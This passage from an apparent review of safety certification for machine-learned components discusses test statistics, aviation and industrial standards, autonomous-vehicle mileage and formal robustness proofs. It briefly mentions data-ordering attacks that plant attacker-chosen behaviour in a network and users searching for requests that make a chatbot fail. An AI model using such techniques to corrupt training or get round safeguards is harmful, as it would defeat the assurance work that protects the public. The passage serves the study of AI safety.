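Vidot and colleagues also use the example of a runway detector. Nobody can describe in words every way a runway can look in different weather, light and sensor conditions. Developers therefore collect perhaps millions of images and hope these will cover what the written requirements leave out. The National Academies go further and call the training examples the specification of a learned component.

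Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Developers have to assume that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms do not easily satisfy this assumption.

Mistakes in the data become part of the specification. If an annotator forgets to draw a box around a pedestrian, training teaches the network to treat that person as background. Correct labels can also teach a network the wrong rule. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. In its training pictures, the snow predicted the label as well as the animal did. Held-out pictures from the same collection would probably share this pattern, so the network could score well on them by detecting snow. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by altering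 the backgrounds and checking whether the answers change.

This should worry safety engineers in particular, because the record of aircraft accidents shows that requirements are already the weakest part of their process. With a learned component, some requirements exist only in a dataset that no reviewer can read in full. In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, another discussion on the mailing list, Chambers (2025) describes Tesla's requirements specification as thousands of hours of video.

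The data need not be the whole specification, though. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". Engineers can specify how far away the pedestrian may be, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many times in a row the network may be wrong before the car does something unsafe. Burton turns these details into a contract. The contract lists assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs, and the system is acceptably safe if

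P(guarantees hold, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion.

Engineers usually estimate this probability by counting failures on test pictures, which treats every picture as equally likely. Suppose a detector gets 1 percent of 9,000 daytime pictures wrong and 10 percent of 1,000 night pictures. Its overall error rate is 1.9 percent. The same detector would have an error rate of 5.5 percent in a car that drives half the time at night. Burton points out that nobody knows the true mix of conditions for something as complex as automated driving, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation. Burton expects engineers will usually also need targeted tests of the model's weaknesses and evidence that safeguards catch its errors.

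### Why equal test scores need not mean equal behaviour

Training on the same data can produce different networks. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same kind of image classifier many times and changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The networks scored almost identically on ordinary held-out pictures, but their scores varied much more on pictures that the researchers had pixelated or otherwise degraded. The researchers found a similar effect in networks that look for eye disease when they tested those networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently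 elsewhere.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that the order of the training examples matters too. An attacker who controls only the order can slow training, undo its progress or make the network learn a behaviour the attacker chooses. An auditor could therefore inspect every training picture and still miss the cause of a dangerous behaviour.

Later work has narrowed the first of these concerns. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many models and found that those with better scores on ordinary tests usually also did better on data from a different setting, with exceptions that included classifying tissue images from different hospitals. In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) studied repeated training runs on two standard image datasets. Test scores varied from run to run, mostly because a test set is a limited sample.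 The networks had nearly the same accuracy across the full range of images that the test set represents. The choice of random seed therefore makes little difference to average performance in familiar conditions.

A safety case also has to cover particular situations, and an average can hide differences between them. Two detectors that are each 97 percent accurate on 10,000 pictures both get 300 wrong, but not necessarily the same 300. One might make scattered mistakes on distant figures while the other misses most wheelchair users. A certification engineer therefore has reason to treat a retrained network as a new component, even if its score has not changed.

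### The comparison of 97 percent with one in a billion

The National Academies illustrate the gap between the communities by comparing error rates. They report that the best computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0 percent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, while a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component commonly needs an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. They conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot make up the difference.

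The second number in the comparison has no unit. ImageNet errors are errors per picture. In aviation, 10⁻⁹ is the probability per flight hour of a single type of catastrophic failure. Rushby reconstructs this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, there are 100 ways for a catastrophe to happen. If no catastrophe is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each of these failures can have a probability of only about one in a billion per hour.

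The 97.0 percent figure, which the National Academies take from *EfficientNet*, a 2019 paper by Tan and Le, is also generous. It is the share of pictures for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The first guess was right about 84 percent of the time. But many ImageNet mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of terrier, would be harmless on a road.

If a car's detector processes ten pictures a second and gets 3 percent of them wrong, it will make about 1,080 errors an hour. Few of these errors would necessarily cause a hazard, as in McDermid and Jia's similar example.

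Suppose that a detector checks ten pictures a second and gets 3 percent of them wrong, and that only ten wrong pictures in a row, a full second of error, can lead to a hazard. If the errors were independent, such a run would occur about once in 50 billion hours. But a detector that misses someone in one picture will often miss the same person a tenth of a second later. If each wrong picture had a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, runs of ten or more would occur about 42 times an hour at the same 3 percent error rate.

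Despite these objections, the National Academies' practical advice to add radar or other safeguards and make networks report when their outputs are uncertain still holds. But the size of the gap the Academies describe, between 97 percent and 99.9999999 percent, has no clear meaning. To judge whether a detector is good enough, an engineer needs to know how its errors cluster and how the rest of the car handles them.

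### Does a rigorous process make software safer?

Safety engineers also have to justify the step from what they measure to what they claim. Rushby calls this a conundrum. Aviation rules permit fewer failures when the consequences are worse, yet the higher levels of DO-178B require only more evidence that the software is correct, and it is not obvious why more of that evidence should mean a lower failure rate.

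Rushby's answer draws on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, and starts from the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A perfect program cannot fail, so for any single use

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given that the program is imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on random testing to show that its probability of failure is below about one in a thousand. Aircraft certifiers in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so the development process has to make imperfection extremely unlikely. More evidence of correctness makes imperfection less likely, which resolves the conundrum in principle.

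If DO-178B alone accounted for a failure rate of one in a billion, it would have to leave only about a one in a billion chance of a dangerous flaw. Rushby doubts that it does. Several incidents involving software flaws suggest an overall failure rate of perhaps one in 10 million hours or worse. Aircraft software also undergoes extensive whole-system testing, for which developers take no credit under DO-178B. Rushby considers it plausible that this testing brings the chance that flawed software fails below one in a thousand, in which case the DO-178B process may reduce the chance of a flaw only to about one in 10,000. These rough estimates suggest that much of the software's reliability comes from something other than the standard.

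Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that no modern aircraft accident has come from a verification failure is consistent with this, but the claim is narrow because investigators blame the requirements when software meets them and the result is dangerous. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw although its software had met its requirements. The accident record is good evidence that the industry catches dangerous coding errors, but it does not show that following the whole standard will produce a safe aircraft, or which of its objectives matter.

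Daniels, who works in aircraft software verification, could find no public data on the defect rate at any DO-178B level. One published study used static analysis on software for a military transport aircraft and found no significant difference between Level A and Level B code. That is weak evidence against the levels, since Level A has only one more objective than Level B and an anomaly in the code may never cause a failure. Daniels proposes a better test, in which teams verify the same existing program to each level in turn and record how many defects they find relative to the effort spent.

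Several other things could explain the good record. Rushby mentions long experience, a strong safety culture, slow changes in aircraft design and thorough accident investigations. Pilots also prevent some software failures from becoming accidents. When a faulty sensor unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight near Perth, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally.

Johansson and Koopman (2022) raise similar doubts about the car industry's standards in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*. They accept that standards seem to help, but find that nobody knows how much each required activity contributes. In their view, the only basis for predicting safety from rigour is that experts consider the prescribed rigour sufficient. They want manufacturers to use results from the road to find out which practices work. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon raises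 the same problem for IEC 61508, which lets developers combine two independent versions of a function at one safety integrity level and claim the next level up. Graydon knew of no evidence that this is valid in every setting where engineers apply the standard.

Chambers, who has worked on control systems for decades, rejects the idea that nobody knows how standards work, citing clients who began to write down requirements formally, control changes and bring in independent testers because their contracts required compliance and they would not get paid without it. Jones (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, is unconvinced and replies that conventional systems already rely on expert opinion. Chambers makes a good case that standards improve how companies behave, but gives no failure rates from before and after, so the argument cannot show how much safety a particular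 level provides.

Chambers considers the standards inapplicable to a control system that contains AI. Daniels warns that if nobody knows why DO-178B works, people who cut parts of it to save money may remove something essential. Developers of learned components face a similar risk, because they have to do without traceability and structural coverage and cannot look up how much safety they lose.

A good record is also easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on this point. Regulators can see that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they must judge whether it will be one of the rare exceptions. They are more confident when the new type resembles older ones, as most passenger aircraft do. A learned component has no such series of predecessors built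 in the same way.

### Who checks the evidence

Evidence is more convincing when the people who produce it do not also judge it. DO-178B requires people outside the development team to carry out some of its objectives. The US Federal Aviation Administration does not have enough staff to check all this work, so it approves engineers employed by the manufacturers to do much of the checking on its behalf. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest, but these engineers know the system better than an outsider would, and there are enough of them to follow a project through several reviews. Chambers, however, cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an argument against self-regulation.

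Outside assessors do not guarantee strict judgement either. Graydon mentions anecdotes about developers who shop around for a lenient assessor, which vague standards make easier. ISO 26262, for example, highly recommends control flow analysis for checking a design but only recommends formal verification, although Graydon considers control flow analysis a formal analysis too. Two honest assessors could disagree about what the standard requires.

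For machine learning, the National Academies recommend a verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. The data has to be independent too because test pictures from the developers' collection are likely to have the same gaps as the training pictures. The National Academies also propose that several teams write requirements separately, since close agreement would suggest that the requirements are right.

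Bloomfield and Rushby found no comparable separation in the corporate and national safety frameworks for advanced AI they examined. The frameworks' evidence comes from methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests provide very low confidence. When the tests reveal a problem, the usual remedy is to adjust the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

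Machine learning has one advantage over avionics. Anyone with a published model and a public benchmark can repeat the measurement, even if no assessor has reviewed it. Avionics companies submit their evidence to assessors but do not publish their internal data. Rushby observes that outside researchers can usually learn how well DO-178B worked on a project only from the incident report after a failure.

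## Can testing and operating experience show that a system is safe enough?

A regulator who has only process evidence has to guess how often a new system will fail. An alternative is to run the system and count the failures. Machine learning researchers count failures on test data, and reliability statisticians count them over hours, miles or demands. But the rarer the failures have to be, the longer the test has to run.

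### The 3/p rule

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and that the runs are independent of one another. The probability of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p need a test so long that a system no better than p would pass it at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

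Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure per run is below a small value p requires about 3/p failure-free runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. For 99 percent confidence, the number is about 4.6/p. If one failure occurs and nobody changes the system, the number of runs required for 95 percent confidence rises to about 4.7/p.

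The same rule applies to hours of continuous operation. A target of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running day and night would need about 340 years.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 includes such figures in Annex D to its seventh part. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its table, which at 95 percent confidence comes to this:

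| Integrity level | Permitted failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Permitted failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The annex applies the rule to the strict end of each range, while Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies it to the lenient end and gets numbers a tenth as large.

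### What the 1993 papers rule out

Two papers from 1993 made safety engineers confront how long such testing would take. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten copies.

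They also examined a possible shortcut, using a reliability growth model to project how much rarer failures will become as programmers find and fix bugs. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug would take 340,000 years to appear.

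Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can try ten inputs a second, the expected test time is about 16 months. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

In the other paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University London asked how much a period of failure-free running should change an assessor's beliefs. If the assessor has no other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure is therefore very little evidence that the system will run for a billion more. Strigini later summarised the result for airliners by saying that the flying done before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence people already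 had in a failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

The two papers rule out showing, before a system enters service and from its test record alone, that it meets an extremely demanding target. A system may still be that reliable. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a discussion on the mailing list for safety engineers, Littlewood (2015) infers from Boeing's accident statistics that the critical computers in aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have achieved about one failure in 100 million hours. But it took hundreds of millions of hours of flying to find that out. Littlewood adds that it may be best not to fly on a new type of aircraft until it has flown a few million hours without failure.

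The papers also do not rule out testing for modest targets. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed up to one failure in 1,000 demands, because a hard-wired system and other protections backed it up. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this target.

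Safety engineers still disagree about how far the 1993 result applies. In February 2025 the software executive Paul Sherwood told the mailing list about a plan to model the failure rates of complex software statistically (the thread is titled *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*). Ladkin replied that Littlewood and Strigini had shown that statistics cannot establish in advance that a function meets SIL 2, 3 or 4, and was astonished that people still did not know this. Jones read the paper as saying only that the work may cost too much, and later called it a position paper with "back of the envelope calculations". Ladkin answered that the calculations are precise. When Sherwood said that many results from the 1990s had since been improved, Ladkin asked how anyone would improve established mathematics.

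Ladkin is right that nobody will improve on 3/p when the test record is the only evidence, but "SIL 2 to 4" is too broad. Sizewell B's target of one failure in 1,000 demands is at the strict end of SIL 2, and testers met it. For continuous operation, SIL 2 needs 30 million hours, which a thousand units accumulate in three and a half years. Jones's reading fits a mass-produced device of this kind, where the obstacle is cost, but not a new flight control system with a target of one in a billion, because no airline will ever own enough copies.

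### The annex on operating histories

Manufacturers would like to use the table in Annex D for software that already has a long operating record. Ladkin describes a typical case in which a company wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. The lenient version of the rule requires 30 million hours.

After an inquiry from industry in 2010, Ladkin examined the annex and concluded that it is not a helpful guide. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) drafted a replacement that states the conditions the mathematics requires. The chance of failure must stay constant and must not depend on what happened earlier. Somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure. The inputs in the new use must follow the same distribution as the inputs in the record.

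Ladkin takes the last condition literally and gives an example to show why. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it does not perform its normal function. The operating record will usually contain no such episode. If the combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the new inputs match the old ones in every other respect. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

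Nuclear protection systems come close to meeting the conditions, because they respond to rare demands and return to the same starting state after each one. Operating systems are much harder to assess this way, because everything that happens between start-up and shutdown can affect what happens next. The whole sequence therefore counts as one very large input, which will probably never recur. The second sentence of Annex D calls the approach "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, but Ladkin considers a statistical claim for one close to infeasible.

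Other engineers reject the idea of a software failure rate because software does not wear out, and a program that fails on some input will fail every time it gets that input. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, concludes that software either works in its context of use or does not. Littlewood accepts the premise but points out that nobody knows when an input that causes a failure will arrive, so the time of the failure is uncertain and probability is the tool for describing it.

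Daniels and Tudor later supported their side with examples. In one, a program that cannot handle 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failing, and it fails the next day. They see this as misplaced confidence. But under the 3/p rule, 35,040 hours support only the claim that the program fails less than once in about 11,700 hours. That claim is true, because the program fails once in about 35,000 hours.

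Their example is more damaging if a hundred copies run side by side. Together they accumulate 3.5 million failure-free hours, enough to claim less than one failure per million hours, and then all hundred fail on the same day. The hours are not independent, because every copy has the same date. Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake to test such a system without sampling all the dates on which it will run, and say this is no reason to abandon statistics. They are right, but an assessor has to suspect that the date matters before including it in the sample, and the developer in the GPS case did not suspect it.

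Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on nearly 30 years of good experience with aircraft software developed under DO-178B and its successor DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, but a loose one, because it does not show that following the standard caused the good record. The standards also differ. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while the committee that wrote DO-178C gave no guidance on software reliability models because it had no confidence in their results.

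The replacement for Annex D did not settle what a long, nearly fault-free operating record can show. Ladkin (2021), in *Current Affairs in Standardisation*, mentions colleagues with tens of thousands of simple, software-driven sensors in the field and essentially no software fault in two decades. If 20,000 sensors had run continuously for 20 years, they would have accumulated 3.5 billion hours, enough for SIL 4 in Annex D's table. Yet Ladkin writes that the question of exactly what argument the makers can build on this record remains essentially unanswered. In the February 2025 thread, Ladkin described a similar product, developed under the first edition of IEC 61508. According to a colleague at the company, the standard has no provision for accepting such software on its record once the requirements have changed.

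### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known use of the 3/p rule is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to give 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

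Stronger claims require far more driving. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need 400 years to drive.

Their calculation came up on the safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Jones complained that its assumptions were simplistic and saw no connection to human accident numbers, although the 1.09 figure comes from US government statistics on human driving. Jones objected more convincingly that 100,000 cars, rather than 100, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years if each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year.

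That arithmetic is correct, but a company can hardly test 100,000 unapproved cars on public roads. Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock ask whether test-driving can justify letting such cars onto the roads in large numbers, not whether cars already in wide use have proved safe.

Koopman, who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, called the study dated and listed what it leaves out. Every software update, perhaps weekly, or change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles driven before it. The death rate for human drivers varies widely with circumstances, and companies have an incentive to choose a comparison that makes their cars look safer. An average can also hide specific dangers that people would not accept, such as a shift of risk from one group of road users to another.

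Ladkin thought neither the question nor the mathematics was dated, but was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cite neither of the 1993 papers. Strigini agreed with Koopman that the assumptions are normally wrong, but still defended the calculation. The calculation assumes that nothing changes and that every mile counts, so it gives the most favourable case. If a company's record is too short even under those assumptions, its claim fails without further argument. Most of Koopman's objections therefore strengthen RAND's conclusion.

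### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics takes into account what engineers know about a car before its first mile, which the 3/p rule ignores. An assessor expresses initial beliefs about the failure rate as probabilities, called a prior, and updates them as results come in. The outcome is a probability that the car is safe enough, whereas the 95 percent in the 3/p rule is only the probability that a car whose failure rate is at the limit would fail the test.

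A full prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and no assessor has evidence for that much detail. When failures are few or absent, the details the assessor made up can determine the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the car.

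In their main example, the developers want a car with 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Before road testing, the assessor is 90 percent confident that they have succeeded, perhaps because a simple and well-verified safety system can always bring the car to a stop. The assessor wants to become 95 percent confident in a weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

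The least favourable prior has just two possibilities. There is a 90 percent chance that the car exactly meets the goal and a 10 percent chance that it is very slightly worse than human drivers. A much worse car would soon give itself away, whereas this one is hard to tell from a good one. Now suppose that the car drives 69 million miles without a death:

- A car that meets the goal would manage this with a probability of 0.993.
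- A car slightly worse than human drivers would manage it with a probability of 0.471.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the car meets the goal is now

(0.9 × 0.993) / (0.9 × 0.993 + 0.1 × 0.471) ≈ 0.95.

An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence needs 69 million miles of driving, compared with RAND's figure of 275 million. An assessor who starts with 50 percent needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's, and one who starts with only 10 percent needs 476 million. Evidence from before the road tests can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but only if it justifies 90 percent confidence. The two communities disagree about whether it can do so for learned components.

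By the same formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million. The increase is so large because of another of the assessor's inputs, a lower limit on the death rate. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile because even a perfectly controlled car can burst a tyre. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that any car meeting the goal has a death rate at this limit. A death would be extremely unlikely with such a car, so it is strong evidence that the tested car doesn't meet the goal. With a limit of 10⁻¹² per mile, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. An assessor who uses the method after a fatal accident therefore has to justify the choice of limit, which made no practical difference before the accident.

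Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80 percent confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. It needs more because the assessor started with 90 percent confidence that the old version met the goal, but has claimed only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

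All of these figures depend on the assumption that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. But a car that runs into sudden bad weather may make several mistakes in a row. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt the assumption. A long run without failures may then show only that successes tend to follow successes. They find that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, even a perfect record will eventually lower that confidence, so the assessor should not bother to test it.

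### What a long driverless record could show

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Even with no deaths over that distance, the 3/p rule would support only a claim of fewer than 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Now suppose that a fleet of driverless taxis has covered 270 million miles, about as far as RAND's calculation requires, and has been involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

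The number of miles is large enough to measure the reduction in injury crashes. If comparable drivers have two injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 540 over this distance, and 82 percent fewer is 97. By chance, the count could easily have been 80 or 118 instead, which would put the reduction anywhere from 78 to 85 percent. Chance cannot explain a difference this large, so any serious doubt has to be about whether the comparison is fair.

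Deaths are at least about a hundred times rarer. At the average human rate, 270 million miles would bring about three. If the fleet's cars had been involved in no fatal crashes, the 3/p rule would give 94.7 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as the average driver. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, even if another driver caused it, because the human rate includes the deaths of people who did nothing wrong. Even with no fatal crashes, 270 million miles could only just support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, and could not show an 82 percent reduction in deaths.

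The injury record would make a lower death rate likely without measuring it. Deaths would also fall by 82 percent if the same share of injury crashes were fatal for the fleet as for human drivers. That share may differ, because a computer makes different mistakes from a person. It doesn't drink or speed, which should make its crashes milder, but it might fail at high speed in some rare situation that a person would handle easily.

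The choice of comparison drivers matters most for deaths. RAND's average death rate includes crashes involving drunk drivers and crashes on fast country roads, while a robotaxi mostly replaces a sober driver in a city. If such drivers had half the average death rate, the fleet would need 550 million miles without a death. Koopman's warning about flattering baselines applies to injuries whenever a company makes the comparison itself. But an 82 percent reduction in injuries would disappear only if the comparison drivers' true injury rate were less than a fifth of the rate the company used.

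Results from one kind of road may not apply to another. If the fleet drove most of its miles on slow city streets, a serious weakness on freeways might not show in the average. A count of injury crashes also excludes near misses, which may be the first sign of such a weakness.

Software changes are the hardest problem in principle. In the December 2025 thread, Chambers insisted that any change to a line of code or a network parameter invalidates claims from operating hours, and cited a 2019 outage in which one bad firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. On this view, the fleet's 270 million miles are many short records of different programs. Zhao and colleagues are less strict, and suggest that the accident rate may stay roughly constant through updates if simpler safety systems, which do not learn, catch most of the errors.

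A steady injury rate over many versions would also be evidence about the company's update process, and would justify some confidence that the next version is no worse. The company could check a new version's injury rate within weeks of release, but it could not check the death rate that soon, and a bad update can reach every car in the fleet before anyone notices.

Such a record would not refute RAND or the 1993 papers if the company had collected its miles by carrying passengers. A regulator could use it to judge in hindsight whether allowing the service was right. A new competitor with different software would have to collect its own miles.

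### The assumption that test data resemble use

Ladkin's condition that future inputs must match past ones closely resembles the "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) assumption in machine learning. Researchers usually assume that training examples, test examples and all future inputs are independent draws from one probability distribution.

If test cases are independent random samples of the cases a system will meet in use, a test score predicts future performance with a known margin of error. When a detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 pictures, the 3/p rule gives 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 0.03 percent. When there are mistakes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, shows that about 18,400 pictures are enough to measure any model's error rate to within one percentage point at the same confidence. Developers have offered aviation regulators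 related results called generalisation bounds, which link a model's errors on its training data to its errors on new data.

Researchers usually meet the assumption by shuffling a collection of examples and splitting it at random into training and test sets. This makes the two sets similar to each other, but it doesn't make either resemble next winter's traffic. The examples also may not be independent. Ten thousand frames from five drives contain much less information than ten thousand pictures of different streets, and a random split puts nearly identical frames in both sets. Careful researchers therefore keep all the frames from a drive in the same set.

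Many researchers defend the assumption as good enough for their purpose of finding the better of two methods. Miller and colleagues support this defense with their finding that models with better ordinary scores usually also do better in new settings. But an engineer cannot get a failure rate from a ranking, and the better of two detectors may still be far too dangerous to use in a car.

Other methods relax the assumption that test data match the conditions of use. The simplest is to reweight the test results so that night pictures, for example, count in proportion to the amount of night driving expected in use. This works as long as only the mix of conditions changes between testing and use, and the test set includes all of them. If it has no pictures of fog, reweighting can't show how well the system works in fog.

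Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine reweighting with tests of robustness. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate how often the model goes wrong within each cell. They then multiply this error rate by the probability that an input in real use falls into the cell, and add up the results:

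P(error on a random input) = Σ P(input falls in cell) × P(error within cell).

The cell probabilities form the operational profile, which describes how people will use the system. Reliability engineers have long relied on such profiles for conventional software. Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The method estimates use explicitly instead of assuming that the test set resembles it, so an assessor can question the estimate. That estimate is hard to make for a camera because the number of cells grows enormously with the number of pixels, and most cells will never contain a test picture.

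Some statisticians want to make such evidence a condition of use. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommends that anyone deploying AI where the stakes are high should check whether its inputs resemble the training data and give clear evidence of how well it performs when they do not. This check is difficult for large language models because the public usually has no description of their training data. The Society also finds that benchmarks for these models are often narrow and do not reflect the tasks people use them for.

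Reweighting doesn't help when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure. Daniels and Tudor make this point about conventional software, which may run normally for years until the right conditions trigger a function that an attacker has hidden in it. The same applies to chatbots. A million harmless conversations with ordinary users support the claim that fewer than three in a million such conversations go wrong, but they don't bound the failure rate for a user who has spent a week looking for a request that causes a failure.

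## What can formal methods prove about a learned system?

Formal methods are ways of specifying software or hardware mathematically and proving that it meets the specification. Such a proof can cover every input in a defined set, including those an attacker would choose, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the aircraft industry does very little formal verification. An engineer who turns down a neural network is therefore usually comparing it with software that people have read and tested but not proved correct.

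### Formal proof in certification practice

The aviation standard DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, gives the conditions under which developers may use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and developers must justify the assumptions behind it. Developers who replace tests with proofs also lose the coverage measurements that reveal missing requirements and unexplained code, so they must look for these another way. They must still run some tests on the real processor, because a proof about a program does not show that the program and the hardware work together.

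The industrial counterpart is IEC TS 61508-3-2, a supplement to IEC 61508. Ladkin, who led the team writing it, described the draft in December 2021 as deliberately minimal. It lists the documents developers must produce if they claim to have used formal methods. For example, developers who turn an abstract design into a more detailed one must formally compare the two. Ladkin gave two reasons for not writing a guide to the methods themselves. A guide could only be advisory, whereas this document is binding. Many mature methods also depend on commercial tools such as SCADE and SPARK, and the IEC does not allow its standards to mention commercial products.

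Full proofs of real software exist. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme, Ammann cites the HACMS project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers put formally verified components, including an operating system core called seL4, into vehicles such as a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But such proofs take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that they spent about 20 person-years on the proof and its tools, for about 8,700 lines of code. Ammann adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

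The seL4 team started from a precise description of what an operating system core should do. Engineers could apply the same methods to the program that runs a neural network, but researchers have to prove properties of the trained weights to learn anything about the network's behaviour.

### How a tool proves robustness

The property they study most is local robustness. Take a picture x that the network f labels correctly, and a small distance ε. The network is robust at x if

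f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ in which each pixel value differs from x by at most ε.

Testing cannot establish this. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can change by up to two steps in either direction on the usual 255-step brightness scale, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures to try.

A verification tool usually begins by searching for a counterexample, changing the pixels in whatever direction pushes the network towards a different label. If the search fails, the tool calculates limits on what each artificial neuron can output, layer by layer, to try to prove that no counterexample exists. Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

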